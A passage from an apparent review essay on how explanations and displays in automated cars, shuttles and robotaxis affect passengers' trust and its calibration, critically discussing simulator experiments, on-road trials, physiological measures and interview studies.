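This experiment comes closer to testing calibration than most. Vague sentences would sound the same whether the software was good or bad, so they can't help passengers tell the difference. With specific sentences, perceived safety differed by about 1.1 points between the better and worse software. But this shows only that people's feelings followed how well the car recognized things. The driving never got worse, so the experiment can't show whether those feelings would follow how well the car drove. The questionnaires also measured perceived safety and anxiety rather than trust.

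### Good driving with a false explanation

Researchers can avoid the problem of different routes by showing people the same drive with different explanations. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested this online with 232 people in the United States, whose average age was 24. Participants watched simulated clips, 10 to 30 seconds long, in which a car dealt with events such as a flat tyre or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each person saw nine scenes, with three versions of each. In one version the explanation was true, for example "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In another, the explanation gave the right action but the wrong reason, naming a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. In the third, both were wrong, and the braking car announced that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

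| Average response | True explanation | False reason | False action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

People disliked false explanations. Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people also thought less of the driving, although it was identical in all three versions. A wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by about 1.5 points, and a wrong action lowered it by a further 0.8.

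People's confidence in the driving was also 0.45 points lower when the falsely announced action would have caused a crash than when it would not have. This makes sense if people treat an announcement as evidence of the car's plan. A car that announces a turn into oncoming traffic and then drives straight on may have a faulty voice system, but it may also have come close to turning.

The setting probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be on a real ride. People watched the same scene three times with conflicting explanations, had a clear view of the pedestrian and had nothing else to do, whereas a passenger who was reading would miss many such mistakes. The only explanation in each false clip was also wrong. Omeiza and colleagues' participants, by contrast, heard 21 correct announcements and one wrong one, and felt no less safe than on the vague ride. An occasional error may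 therefore do little harm if the car's explanations are usually right. By the end of the experiment, Kaufman and colleagues' participants trusted automated vehicles in general about as much as before, though they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well.

The experiment measured how much people trusted the car, not whether that trust was well founded. Since the driving was the same, at most one of the three confidence scores can be right, but nothing in the data shows which. Testing whether true explanations help people recognize bad driving would have required clips of bad driving. The researchers had unintentionally made three, in which the car broke the speed limit, crossed the centre line or failed to give way properly, but they removed these before the analysis.

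Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the interface might have separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system, so that passengers don't mistake a fault in one for a fault in the other. They add that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected. This objection is serious because, if the same camera supplies both the braking and the spoken explanations, an indicator showing that the driving system is fine would reassure passengers just when they had reason to doubt it.

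### A robot that is wrong a third of the time

Two Virginia Tech experiments varied how much a robot explained and how often it was right. Participants sat at the wheel of a simulated Level 3 car while a small humanoid robot beside them described events and asked them to take over. On the first drive, the robot always gave its reasons. On the second, it gave only a basic message, such as "Please take over", and the driver could ask for more. For about half the drivers, everything the robot announced was true.

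*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) reports an experiment with 30 participants, 15 of whom had a robot that gave false information one time in three. These drivers noticed, since they rated the system's accuracy at 4.87 out of 7, compared with 5.73 in the other group. But their stated trust was not significantly lower (p = 0.17), so the questionnaire did not clearly show that trust fell as it should have.

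Their behaviour differed more. Drivers with the inaccurate robot were slower to take over (2.45 seconds on average, against 1.54 seconds for the others), perhaps because they checked the road first. When the robot gave its reasons unasked, both groups followed its requests about equally often. When it gave only the basic message, drivers with the inaccurate robot followed fewer requests (p = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations kept drivers from adjusting their trust when the robot was unreliable.

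This finding would be important because it would mean that explanations can cause overtrust, but the evidence for it is thin. Drivers ignored only 9 of 240 requests across the whole experiment. The drive with basic messages also always came second, after one group had already listened to false statements for a whole drive. These drivers may have grown more sceptical over time, regardless of the robot's style.

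Following a take-over request is also an unclear measure of trust. Someone who takes over when asked trusts the robot's request but may not trust the car at all. Ignoring the request and letting the car carry on could be a sign of too much trust in the automation.

In a similar experiment with 25 drivers, Zang and Jeon made 40 percent of the robot's information false for one group. *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (2022) reports no significant difference between the groups in stated trust or the number of requests followed. With full explanations, drivers followed 84 percent of the accurate robot's requests and all of the inaccurate robot's requests. With so few drivers, this difference may be chance, but if full explanations encourage people to obey an unreliable robot, Taylor and colleagues should have found the same pattern.

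Drivers with the inaccurate robot reported more effort (41 against 26 out of 100), and when the simulation paused, they answered fewer questions correctly about what was around them. They still reported about as much trust as the others.

Zang and Jeon offer two explanations. Most of the drivers were new to the simulator and may have started with high expectations. The robot also mentioned a sensor malfunction or a decision error at certain points, which may have prepared drivers for its mistakes. If so, reporting an error can keep trust high when it should fall, as a warning before a malfunction might. Ideally, drivers would lose trust only in the part that had failed, but the questionnaire measured trust in the system as a whole.

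Neither experiment found that people's trust ratings were higher when the robot's information was more accurate, but with 12 to 15 people per group, both could have missed a moderate effect. They didn't test whether trust depended on how well the car drove, because it drove equally well for everyone.

Most participants in the 2022 experiment preferred the robot that gave its reasons without being asked. One participant wanted to "confirm if the system detects the situation correctly". Passengers in Hamid and colleagues' study wanted the same from their voice assistant. Passengers can use an explanation to check this only if the explanation is sometimes wrong when the car is wrong.

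### Displays of uncertainty

A car can also show in advance how likely it is to make a mistake. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues put seven bars on a simulated dashboard, each representing a level of uncertainty. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers who could see the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things than drivers who couldn't, but took over faster when they had to. This looks like well-placed reliance, since the drivers apparently used the bars to decide when they could look away.

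Another 2013 experiment, by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, showed some drivers a drawing of an unsure face whenever the situation was unclear. These drivers gave the automation higher trust ratings and kept a larger safety margin when it failed. The display was meant to lower trust at the moments when the face appeared, and a higher overall rating doesn't show whether it did.

In a 2019 study by Kunze and colleagues, 34 participants spent 20 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway while fog came and went. Half of them had a dashboard display of a beating heart with a number beside it. The heart beat 50 times a minute when visibility was over a kilometre and 140 when visibility dropped below about 90 metres. During the drive, the experimenter repeatedly asked participants to rate their current trust in the car as a percentage.

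People with the heartbeat display trusted the vehicle less as the fog thickened and more as it cleared. Trust hardly changed among people without the display, who could see the same fog through the windscreen but presumably didn't know, or didn't think about, how fog affects sensors. In fog, the group with the display also looked at the road more and completed less of a visual search task on a tablet, while the other group's behaviour didn't change.

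Near the end, in thick fog, the car prompted all the drivers to take over because of a stationary vehicle ahead. Drivers with the heartbeat signal had come to trust the car less where they should have, and this made them safer. At the closest point, they were 2.8 seconds from a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other drivers.

This is the clearest evidence of calibration in any of these experiments, and specifically of what Lee and See call temporal specificity, because trust changed from moment to moment with the conditions. But the car failed only once, so for most of the drive people's trust followed a prediction of failure rather than actual failure. Everyone also met the levels of fog in the same order. People who had just read "140" on a screen may have felt that they ought to give a lower percentage. Their eye movements suggest that their answers were sincere,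 but we don't know whether they would have reacted the same way to a heartbeat unrelated to the fog. A third group shown a random heartbeat would have tested whether people were judging the display or just following it.

Participants who used the display also reported more effort and spent about 12 percent of their time looking at it before the take-over request. Even in clear weather, they completed less of the search task than the other group. *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers’ Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload* (2022) describes a less demanding alternative, in which the lighting inside the car shows how reliable the automation currently is.

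Nobody has shown that passengers would benefit from a dashboard display of a racing heart. A driver can respond to the rising number by watching the road, but a passenger in the back can't do anything about it. The display didn't raise the drivers' own heart rates or make them more frustrated, which is mildly encouraging, but those drivers could steer, so passengers may react differently.

#### More trust after learning the limits

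*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) found that a display showing a system's limits raised trust, although it might be expected to lower trust if trust follows ability. Forty people drove a simulated Level 2 car in three sessions over three weeks. The automation could stop working in sharp bends, heavy traffic, fog or places with worn lane markings. Half the drivers had an ordinary display. The other half saw a cloud that grew and changed from yellow to red as a limit approached, along with the reason and what to do. They also heard sounds and felt vibrations through the steering wheel.

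Between the first and last sessions, trust rose by a median of one point out of ten among drivers with the fuller interface and did not change among the others. The fuller interface also improved drivers' knowledge of the limits in bends and traffic jams. But after the automation stopped, those drivers kept to their lane better only in fog.

Monsaingeon and colleagues treat the extra trust as a good result, and it may have been. A driver who knows that the system stops working in sharp bends can reasonably rely on it more on straight roads. But trust may also have risen because more information feels reassuring, as the researchers suggest. The automation had the same limits for everyone and drivers were asked about their trust in the whole system, so the experiment measured only how much they trusted it. It is slightly worrying that drivers trusted the system more but handled most of its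 failures no better.

### Why a fluent reason may be the wrong one

In all these experiments, the researchers knew when an explanation was false. On a real ride, an explanation can contain only true facts and still give the wrong reason for what the car did, without the passenger or the company noticing.

This can happen because the program that writes the explanation is often separate from the one that drives. Some methods examine the driving software's own workings, but others look only at its inputs and outputs and construct a reason that fits. Omeiza and colleagues used a decision tree as a second model to predict the car's action. When it predicted correctly, the passenger heard the tree's reasons, but the driving software could have chosen the same action for different ones.

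The tree's scoring method, SHAP, illustrates the problem. It averages how much each fact changes the prediction across every order in which the facts can be added. Suppose the tree predicts a 10 percent chance of stopping on a clear road, 90 percent with a red light, 70 percent with a stationary cyclist ahead and 100 percent with both. The red light adds 80 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 55. The cyclist adds 60 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 35. If the program mentions every fact that scores above 30, the passenger hears that the car is stopping for a red light and a cyclist.

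These scores describe the tree correctly. But the driving software may have checked the light first and stopped the car without ever registering the cyclist. The passenger cannot detect the error, because the light is red, the cyclist is there and the car does stop. The error could matter a great deal when the light turns green if the software still hasn't registered the cyclist.

Omeiza and colleagues' program could also compare its prediction with the simulator's record of the true situation and switch to fixed rules when the prediction was wrong. A real vehicle on a public road has no such record. If the car brakes for a shadow, a program that relies on the same sensors will probably announce an obstacle, in the same confident voice it uses for real ones.

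Errors are most dangerous for trust calibration when the explanation supports the vehicle's mistake. None of these experiments put passengers in a car that drove badly while its explanations made its driving seem correct. The nearest evidence comes from an older experiment, described by Taylor and colleagues, in which people worked with an automated assistant to recognize targets. More transparency gave the best results when the assistant was reliable and the worst when it was unreliable, apparently because people became complacent. Omeiza and colleagues cite 2019 research in which placebo explanations, which contain no real information, had positive effects similar to those of real explanations.

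Passengers can't check whether the cyclist was a reason for the stop, but a company can replay the stop in a simulator with the cyclist still there and the light changed to green. If the car drives on, the cyclist was not a reason for stopping, and the explanation should not have mentioned one.

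## Trials in real vehicles

Researchers test displays in moving vehicles to include the motion and risk that simulators lack. Some run Wizard-of-Oz trials, in which a hidden human drives while participants believe that the vehicle drives itself. *On road Virtual Reality* notes that this is much simpler and cheaper than maintaining a laboratory simulator, and riders still feel every acceleration and speed hump. Other researchers use an automated vehicle that follows a set route, and a few use one that makes its own decisions in traffic.

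It is easier to display a vehicle's intentions accurately on a set route, because the researchers know in advance what the vehicle will do. In ordinary traffic, the vehicle keeps revising its plan as a cyclist wobbles or a van pulls out, so the display may show a path that the vehicle does not end up following.

### Displays that seemed to help

Jeamin Koo, who led the Stanford simulator experiment on what and why messages, also tested advance alerts in a real car on public roads. Koo's doctoral dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* (2014), reports two simulator experiments with voice alerts and two road experiments with a visual display. Both kinds of advance alert relieved anxiety and increased people's alertness, sense of control and trust.

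Koo's summary calls the driving on the road "more fully autonomous" but does not specify whether a computer or a hidden human was driving. If it was a careful human, much of the extra trust was deserved. Koo also calls the participants drivers, who have more use for alertness than passengers do. The dissertation warns that consumers do not always prefer what makes them safest.

*The influence of system transparency on trust* (Oliveira, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes a British trial in which a computer-driven pod carried 25 people around an indoor arena at low speed. The participants tried four interfaces, from a simple journey tracker to graphics across the whole windscreen that marked hazards and the pod's planned path. They clearly preferred the windscreen graphics and an animated picture of the surroundings. With these two interfaces, they trusted the pod significantly more than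 they had before the trial. Some wondered whether they would want so much information all the time, and some felt motion sick with the more engaging displays.

But people had also ridden in the pod by the time they gave the higher ratings, and riding can raise trust by itself. In an earlier trial, described in *Driving Style* (Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues, 2019), 43 people took four short rides in pods that followed a set route with no driver aboard. Some pods slowed at junctions as if to check round the corner, while others drove straight through as if they already had information that the way was clear. Trust rose over the rides with both styles, with no significant difference between them.

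People also trusted an automated shuttle more after riding in it in a 2020 trial at a British test facility, even though the researchers did not vary its displays. For *Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle*, Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold took 55 people on four trips each with a safety operator aboard, varying the shuttle's speed and the direction people faced.

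To separate a display's effect from the ride's, researchers have to compare similar rides with different displays. In a 2018 pod trial with simpler screens, reported in *Evaluating How Interfaces Influence the User Interaction with Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, Oliveira, Luton and colleagues gave 20 people three rides, each with a different combination of phone, tablet and overhead screen. Trust hardly differed between the combinations (p = 0.68). But these screens showed a map, the pod's position and the arrival time rather than hazards, so the result doesn't contradict the one from 2020.

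### First rides in an automated bus

Two studies in Austria examined what first-time riders want from a screen and how well they understand it. For the first, *What's the Robo-Driver up to?* (2019), Fröhlich, Schatz and colleagues surveyed 56 people who had just ridden an automated minibus in Vienna for ten minutes. The bus followed a pre-programmed track at 10 km/h while a trained operator supervised. Its indoor screen showed a map, but not what the bus had detected or would do next.

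When the researchers asked what a screen should show, 57 percent of riders named something about what the bus had detected or was about to do, such as obstacles and their distance. Fewer mentioned the next stops (36 percent), the remaining travel time (29 percent) or the current speed (21 percent). But the riders had just looked at drawings of screens that marked a pedestrian crossing the road, which may have prompted the most common answer.

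Most riders also expected such screens to increase trust, although some thought they would do so mainly for other passengers. One rider said that people could compare the screen with reality and that "when they match, the passenger trust increases", but didn't mention what should happen when they don't match.

In the second study, 77 visitors to a research exhibition sat in the same bus while it was parked and watched videos of the road ahead on a screen at the front window. A smaller picture in the corner of the screen represented the bus's information screen. Each person saw three versions of this picture, one with text, one with icons and one with a camera view that marked important objects.

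Text was somewhat easier to understand than the marked camera view, but more people preferred the camera view (40 percent, against 30 percent each for text and icons), which showed exactly what the bus had detected. Several participants complained that the icons and the camera view didn't make clear how the bus would respond. One said the system had obviously recognized the pedestrian but should also have announced that the bus would brake.

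Every version of the video included an information screen, so the study can't show whether any of the designs raised trust. Trust was 0.74 points lower on a 5-point scale among people who saw the bus turn into a sharp bend later than expected than among those who saw it brake for a pedestrian. The researchers had delayed the turn on purpose to raise doubts. This is mildly encouraging for calibration, because the screens did not stop people from doubting questionable driving. However, different people saw the two situations, and the bus they sat in was parked, so the late turn put them in no real danger.

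### A covered screen in a commercial robotaxi

*Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort* (Xie, Wang and He, 2025) reports a trial in a commercial driverless taxi in Guangzhou, China. The researchers recruited 16 people who had never ridden in an automated vehicle, even one with a safety driver. Each took two rides around the same 15 km loop, at least three days apart. The taxi handled traffic lights, followed other vehicles and changed lanes to overtake slow ones. The rides averaged just under 30 minutes.

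A screen on the headrest showed the robotaxi's continually updated planned path and the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and cones the robotaxi had detected. Each passenger took two rides, and a cover hid this information on one of them. Half the passengers had the cover on their first ride and half on their second.

Before and after each ride, passengers rated six statements about trust on a 7-point scale. They also rated two statements about whether they could predict the car's behaviour, which the researchers used to measure perceived transparency. The display had no significant effect on trust (p = .3) or perceived transparency (p = .6).

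These two tests include ratings from before each ride, when passengers had not yet seen that ride's display. A sharper test compares how much the ratings rose during rides with and without a visible display. That difference was not significant either (p = .3 for trust and p = .2 for transparency).

The rides themselves did change people's ratings. Perceived transparency was 1.46 points higher after a ride than before it. Trust changed as follows.

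| When passengers answered | Trust compared with before the first ride |
|---|---|
| After the first ride | +0.55 |
| Before the second ride | +0.38 |
| After the second ride | +0.59 |

Trust fell by 0.17 in the days between the rides, almost a third of the gain from the first. The second ride raised it by 0.21, which was not a significant increase. Xie and colleagues conclude that the first ride matters more for trust than the second, and advise robotaxi companies to make first rides comfortable.

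The paper reports the test behind that conclusion as F(1,14) = .08 with p = .04, but an F value that small would give a p-value of about .78, so one of the two numbers is wrong, probably the F value. It may be a misprint for 5.08, which would give p = .04. An F value of .08 would also mean that the difference between the two gains was about ten times as uncertain as the first gain alone, which is hard to believe with the same 16 people. Even if p = .04 is right, it is fairly weak evidence that the first ride matters more.

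### Why the result doesn't make displays useless

Xie and colleagues suggest that companies could treat showing the planned path as optional for trust and perceived transparency. The trial is too small to support this. The researchers report that they could reliably detect only large effects. The difference of 0.34 points between the gains from the two rides barely reached significance, so they could easily have missed a 0.2-point benefit from the display. The sample for first exposure is even smaller, since only eight people could see the display on their first ride.

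The passengers were also unusual. They were 18 to 32 years old, mostly students, and the researchers chose people prone to motion sickness to test whether the display reduced it. Xie and colleagues suggest that young people may already feel they understand the technology, so a display would help them less. An older passenger who does not know how the car detects a cyclist might get more from it.

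A bigger problem is that the researchers gave passengers a reason not to look at the display. Passengers spent the ride watching documentaries about food and history, and their pay depended partly on answering questions about the films afterwards. If the view outside distracted them, an experimenter in the next seat reminded them to watch the video. The planned path appeared only at the edge of the screen.

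The robotaxi also drove smoothly throughout the rides, with nothing like the hard stop on the empty street, so there was little for the display to explain. In such a stop, the display would have shown where the car was going but not why it had braked, which was the information people valued in some simulator experiments.

#### Looking at the screen for 12 seconds

A German test-track trial helps narrow down these explanations, because its rides were not smooth. In *Rearward Seating Orientation Decreases Trust and Increases Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 46 people new to automated vehicles each took six rides in a van. A robot worked the steering and pedals along a recorded route, with a safety driver ready to take over. The van had four dummy cameras on its roof, and the researchers told participants only later that the van couldn't detect anything. It braked abruptly for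 a cyclist, a pedestrian and a stuffed boar that a helper pulled across the road with a rope.

The screens were off on some rides and showed a camera view of the road on others, either plain or with arrows for the next manoeuvre. For some participants, the camera view also had boxes around other road users. None of these displays affected trust, or even how well people thought they could predict the van's manoeuvres.

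Small samples are a less likely explanation here, because the trial did detect a small effect of seating. People facing backwards rated their trust at 4.71 out of 7, compared with 4.88 for those facing forwards (p = .006). A simpler explanation may be that participants were playing a word game with each other and looked at the screens for only 3.6 percent of the ride, or about 12 seconds, as measured by eye-tracking glasses. Unlike the passengers in Guangzhou, they were free to look up, because they had been told to play only as much as felt comfortable.

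This doesn't show that the displays would have worked if people had watched them. The same hazards came up on all six rides, so by the third ride the boar probably surprised few people. A display might have mattered more on the first ride. Still, a company that relies on a silent screen to build trust should expect that many passengers won't be watching it.

#### A feeling of control

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026) report a trial in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* in which 36 people took an eight-minute shuttle ride through real traffic in a 30 km/h zone in Karlsruhe. Software drove the shuttle, with a safety operator aboard as German law requires. Half the riders saw a display that visualized the driving data. They did not trust the shuttle significantly more than the other riders did, but they rated the ride as more enjoyable, the shuttle as easier to use and their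 own sense of control as higher.

Passengers couldn't steer the shuttle with or without the visualization, so the display gave them only a feeling of control. That feeling may be useful to nervous passengers on a first ride, but it would be a drawback if it kept them from worrying when the shuttle was driving badly.

The same group later tested two visualizations with 14 riders. One showed only the speed and the shuttle's laser-scanner picture of its surroundings, and the other added a map and a sign that automated mode was on. Riders preferred the simpler one, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that technical faults or politeness influenced the ratings, but the sample is too small to decide between these explanations.

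### Simulated and real rides

Simulator results look more favourable to displays. In a virtual reality study with 20 participants, Colley (2021) found that all four visualizations tested raised trust compared with no visualization. The 2021 experiment with three identical 7 km rides had a similar result.

Part of the contrast may come from what participants were doing. Someone with nothing to do in a simulator will probably watch the screen, while people on the test track were trying to win a game. Hamid and colleagues' simulated rides showed that a voice can reach a passenger who is looking at a phone, but the trials in Guangzhou, Karlsruhe and on the test track compared visual displays. Xie and colleagues suggest combining the planned path with sounds or vibrations, which seems worth trying in a real robotaxi.

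Passengers also learn a lot from a real ride without any display. During half an hour in Guangzhou, people felt the car brake many times and could have looked up to see it stop at red lights. Afterwards they found it more predictable, whether or not they had seen the planned path. In a short simulated ride, participants may have little besides the display to judge the car by, so the display can influence them more.

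Xie and colleagues contrast their result with that of Oliveira and colleagues, whose trial they describe as Wizard-of-Oz. This is a little misleading, because the pod was automated and only the destination controls in the 2018 trial were faked. Passengers thought they were directing the pod with a phone or tablet, while hidden operators started and stopped it to match the passengers' taps. The more important differences are that the pod drove slowly indoors, away from public traffic, and that the 2020 gain in trust was measured relative to trust before the ride.

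The results may also disagree less than they seem to, since a display that helps a little could produce a significant effect in a simulator and a non-significant one among 16 passengers. A firmer answer would need several hundred first-time riders who were free to watch the road, the screen or their phones. A robotaxi company could run such a trial cheaply by changing what its screens show on some customers' first rides.

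### What an uneventful ride can teach

Someone who expected the robotaxi in Guangzhou to lurch, stall or ignore red lights had good reason to trust it more after a half-hour first ride in which it did none of these things. But the 0.55-point gain from the first ride does not show that passengers had learned how good the robotaxi was.

But passengers learn even less about crashes from an uneventful ride than about the failures of the made-up vehicles A and B. Suppose one robotaxi crashes once every million kilometres on average and another once every 100,000. The chance of completing a 15 km ride without a crash is about 99.9985 percent in the first and 99.985 percent in the second. A passenger who gets out unharmed has practically no more reason than before to think it was the safer one, yet their trust could rise by half a point after riding in either.

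Xie and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with the service's safety record, and they didn't test a worse robotaxi, so their trial can't show whether the ride corrected undertrust or created overtrust.

The gain is harder to interpret because the questionnaire's wording changed after the ride. Beforehand, passengers rated a prediction, "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle". Afterwards they rated "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle", which describes only the one smooth trip they had just taken. A passenger could agree strongly with the second statement and still be unsure about the next trip.

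Two other statements were about refusing to take an automated vehicle in complex traffic or terrible weather. All the rides were on weekdays outside rush hour, so they offered little evidence about the heaviest traffic. Passengers with well-calibrated trust might have felt safer in general while remaining just as cautious about rush hour. The researchers combined all six answers into one score, which can't show whether this happened.

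### Breathing, voices and feelings during the ride

Ratings from before and after a ride also miss what happens during it. A passenger may be frightened at one junction and forget it before filling in the questionnaire. Schneider and colleagues looked for ways to record such moments in eight studies with 144 participants. Not all were passengers, since 11 watched film clips indoors and 18 rode bicycles.

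Some of the measures did not work well in a moving vehicle. A four-electrode headband recorded brain activity, but its data were inconsistent. Better equipment has more electrodes, but some of them would stick out from a passenger's head during hard braking. Riders' watches recorded heart rate, which had no significant relationship with the car's behaviour or the riders' feelings.

A breathing belt was more promising in the last study, in which 32 people sat in the front passenger seat of an automated Audi on city streets, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The researchers picked out the ten moments when each person breathed fastest and mapped them in 25-metre blocks. Riders also tapped emojis on a tablet to record how they felt, and hardly any of the taps were positive. The taps clustered in much the same places as the fast breathing but slightly later, as would be expected if people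 reacted before they reported it.

In one 25-metre block, six riders had one of their breathing peaks as the car changed lanes and came closer to the kerb than usual. Most of the other clusters were at junctions. Junctions may well be stressful, but a car that slows or waits also spends longer in each block, so more peaks would fall there even if breathing varied at random. Comparing peaks per minute in each block would be fairer.

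Fast breathing can also come from talking. The researchers suspected that some peaks in an earlier study came from riders chatting with the safety operator, so they added voice recordings. A speech-recognition model from 2022 invented text for more than half of the passengers. A 2026 model repeated some words but invented none, and it could also separate the passenger's voice from the operator's. These results show that researchers can now find out what passengers say during a ride, but they don't yet show that a voice reveals how much someone trusts the car.

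None of these signals measures trust directly, since a rider may breathe faster from fear, interest or laughter. They are still useful because researchers can match them to the vehicle's record of what it was doing. Riders with well-calibrated trust should react more when the car comes too close to the kerb than when it handles a busy junction well.

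## What first-time passengers say they want to know

Fast breathing can show where a ride unsettled someone, but researchers have to ask what that person wanted to know at the time. Some have interviewed people after a simulated or imagined ride, and others have interviewed people who had ridden in working vehicles.

### The action, the reason or both

In *Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025), 17 licensed drivers in the United States each watched three short first-person videos of an automated vehicle. They were randomly assigned to four groups. Two people heard no explanation, five heard only the action ("Rerouting"), five only the reason ("Severe accident ahead") and five both. An interviewer then asked what they had understood, how they had felt and whether the vehicle seemed trustworthy.

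The two participants who heard nothing were uneasy, although the car drove correctly. One compared the experience to being kidnapped. Four of the five who heard only the action said it took effort to work out the reason for it. Everyone who heard only the reason liked it, partly because the car seemed to detect things they had missed, but two pointed out that one reason can lead to several actions. For example, a car that announces an accident ahead might stop, slow down or leave the motorway.

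All five people who heard both kinds of message liked learning what the car had detected and what it would do about it. Three of them still worried about getting too much information, especially when sounds and visuals came together on busy city streets. Some expected to want less once they were used to the car.

Each person heard only one kind of message, so nobody chose the combination over the others. It drew the fewest complaints, but only five people heard it. Even if only 55 percent of all drivers liked it, five drivers picked at random would all like it about one time in twenty.

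Four of the five who heard only reasons also felt more confident in the car, which made no mistakes in the videos.

Participants also asked for information that none of the messages contained. They wanted to know how a new route would change their arrival time, which side of the road the car would stop on, and whether it was putting safety, speed or comfort first.

### Whether riders need less with practice

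For *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023) interviewed 48 people after a day in a simulator. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset on a moving platform and rode in an automated car and in a small automated vehicle that drives on the pavement. Whenever the traffic rules allowed more than one action, the vehicle played a chime and announced its decision, for example "yellow light ahead; stopping".

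Fourteen people valued these voice alerts, and one called them "double assurance" that the system was keeping up with events. Ten found them barely noticeable, easy to ignore or redundant. An alert that people miss should be louder or earlier, while a redundant one should be removed. The published count combines these complaints, so we can't tell how many people wanted fewer alerts. Half the participants have no recorded opinion.

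One rider thought the alerts had perhaps helped at the beginning but were unnecessary by the end, because "I knew what was going to happen". Hunter and colleagues conclude from comments like this that a vehicle should explain more to new users and less to experienced ones. This is plausible and fits the theory that regular passengers can predict most of what a car will do.

One rider's remark isn't enough to establish this, though. The alerts never became less frequent for any rider, so the study has no comparison between steady and decreasing information. The researchers also matched the afternoon's events to the morning's, so the rider may have learned the simulated events rather than how the vehicle behaves. Nobody checked whether the rider could predict the vehicle's next move. The briefing had described the vehicles as 100 percent reliable, which gave people less reason to listen for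 mistakes.

The trust ratings offer little support for the conclusion that newcomers need more information to build trust. In the first session, the voice alerts came only in the last of three drives. General trust rose significantly before that drive and did not change significantly once the alerts began. The coloured boxes around other road users may have contributed to the earlier rise, but the uneventful driving may have too.

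In a fair test, researchers would randomly give returning passengers either full or gradually reduced announcements, then ask them to predict what the car will do. The researchers would also have to decide which messages to cut. Announcing every yellow light probably becomes tiresome quickly, but reminders of the car's limits may stay useful, as the Chemnitz road study suggested.

### A shuttle that stops and waits for help

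When an automated vehicle can't continue safely, it may stop and wait for a remote operator. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre. Passengers in a stopped shuttle have plenty of time to read, so a longer explanation suits this situation.

Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl tested such explanations online for the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles* (2024). They asked 49 people to imagine that they were riding a shuttle through Berlin to visit a friend and it stopped behind a car blocking the road. Everyone saw pictures of five screens in random order. Each screen in the table showed the information from the row above and added more.

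| What the screen added | Self-rated understanding | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the stop | 2.78 | 4.29 |
| "Obstacle detected" | 3.39 | 4.91 |
| A request for technical assistance | 3.56 | 4.79 |
| The expected delay | 3.86 | 5.16 |
| The remaining steps of the remote assistance | 4.13 | 5.06 |

Self-rated understanding rose by 1.35 points from the first screen to the last. Just mentioning an obstacle accounted for almost half of the gain, and none of the later additions changed understanding significantly compared with the previous screen. Usability didn't fall significantly at any point, so there was no clear sign of overload. But participants could look at a still picture for as long as they liked, without having just felt a jolt or sitting next to a worried stranger.

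These scores measure how well people felt they understood the shuttle. The study did not test their understanding by asking them to explain the stop or predict the shuttle's next move. The last screen was almost bound to score well because it listed what would happen next, and one of the statements people rated was "It's difficult to identify what the system will do next".

When the participants imagined being late for an appointment, they gave more importance to the current time, the arrival time and the delay, so a designer who had asked only relaxed passengers would have underrated all three.

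Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not test whether the screens affected trust. They add that passengers who never have to drive may not need to understand a vehicle to trust it, and may rely on experience or their opinion of its developers. Yet DLR's public summary, *Transparency in highly automated shuttles* (2025), lists stronger passenger trust among the study's results.

### What riders missed on real journeys

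Nordhoff, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *What Impressions Do Users Have after a Ride in an Automated Shuttle?*, interviewed 30 people who had ridden a shuttle around a Berlin business campus in 2017. The ride lasted about ten minutes at an average of 8 km/h, and a steward on board steered around obstacles by hand. Half the riders mentioned strong, abrupt braking. Seventeen had expected a more capable vehicle, and some blamed the media for those expectations.

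One rider suggested that the shuttle could announce "obstacle ahead" to explain why it was stopping. Another wanted a display like those on trains, showing what comes next. Riders of the automated bus in Vienna wanted similar things. The Berlin riders raised the subject in a general conversation about shuttles that was mostly about other topics. Twenty riders talked about waiting times and availability, and eighteen about speed.

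An announcement would have made the braking easier to understand but would not have improved it. Before the ride, one rider would probably have agreed to try the shuttle on public roads without a steward. Afterwards, the rider's answer was "Rather not!" This change of mind seems sensible, since the shuttle had needed a steward to get past a parked van, but a reassuring message might have prevented it.

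Commercial robotaxis drive much better than this shuttle did, but their passengers still encounter things they can't interpret. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people in China who had taken anywhere from one to more than a hundred rides. One of them noticed the words "sensor lost" on the dashboard during a second ride and didn't know what they meant. The rider thought a more nervous person could have found this quite scary. The message disclosed a limit of the vehicle, as calibrated trust requires, but a passenger who can't tell whether a fault is trivial or serious can't adjust their trust correctly.

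Another passenger's robotaxi met a second robotaxi at a turn, and neither moved for ten or twenty minutes. The screen kept showing the real reason for the stop, a car ahead, but the passenger was still confused because it didn't show why the other car wasn't moving or how the wait would end. The fuller screens in the German study would have helped more, if someone really had asked for assistance.

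Riders also wanted to know what to do in an emergency. One looked for a help button but found none in an obvious place. The researchers had the same problem when they took 22 rides themselves. During one ride, the car drove so slowly that the passenger panicked, and eventually found a telephone icon on the screen. A remote safety driver stopped the car, but the company never explained what had gone wrong.

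### Passengers who can't see the screen

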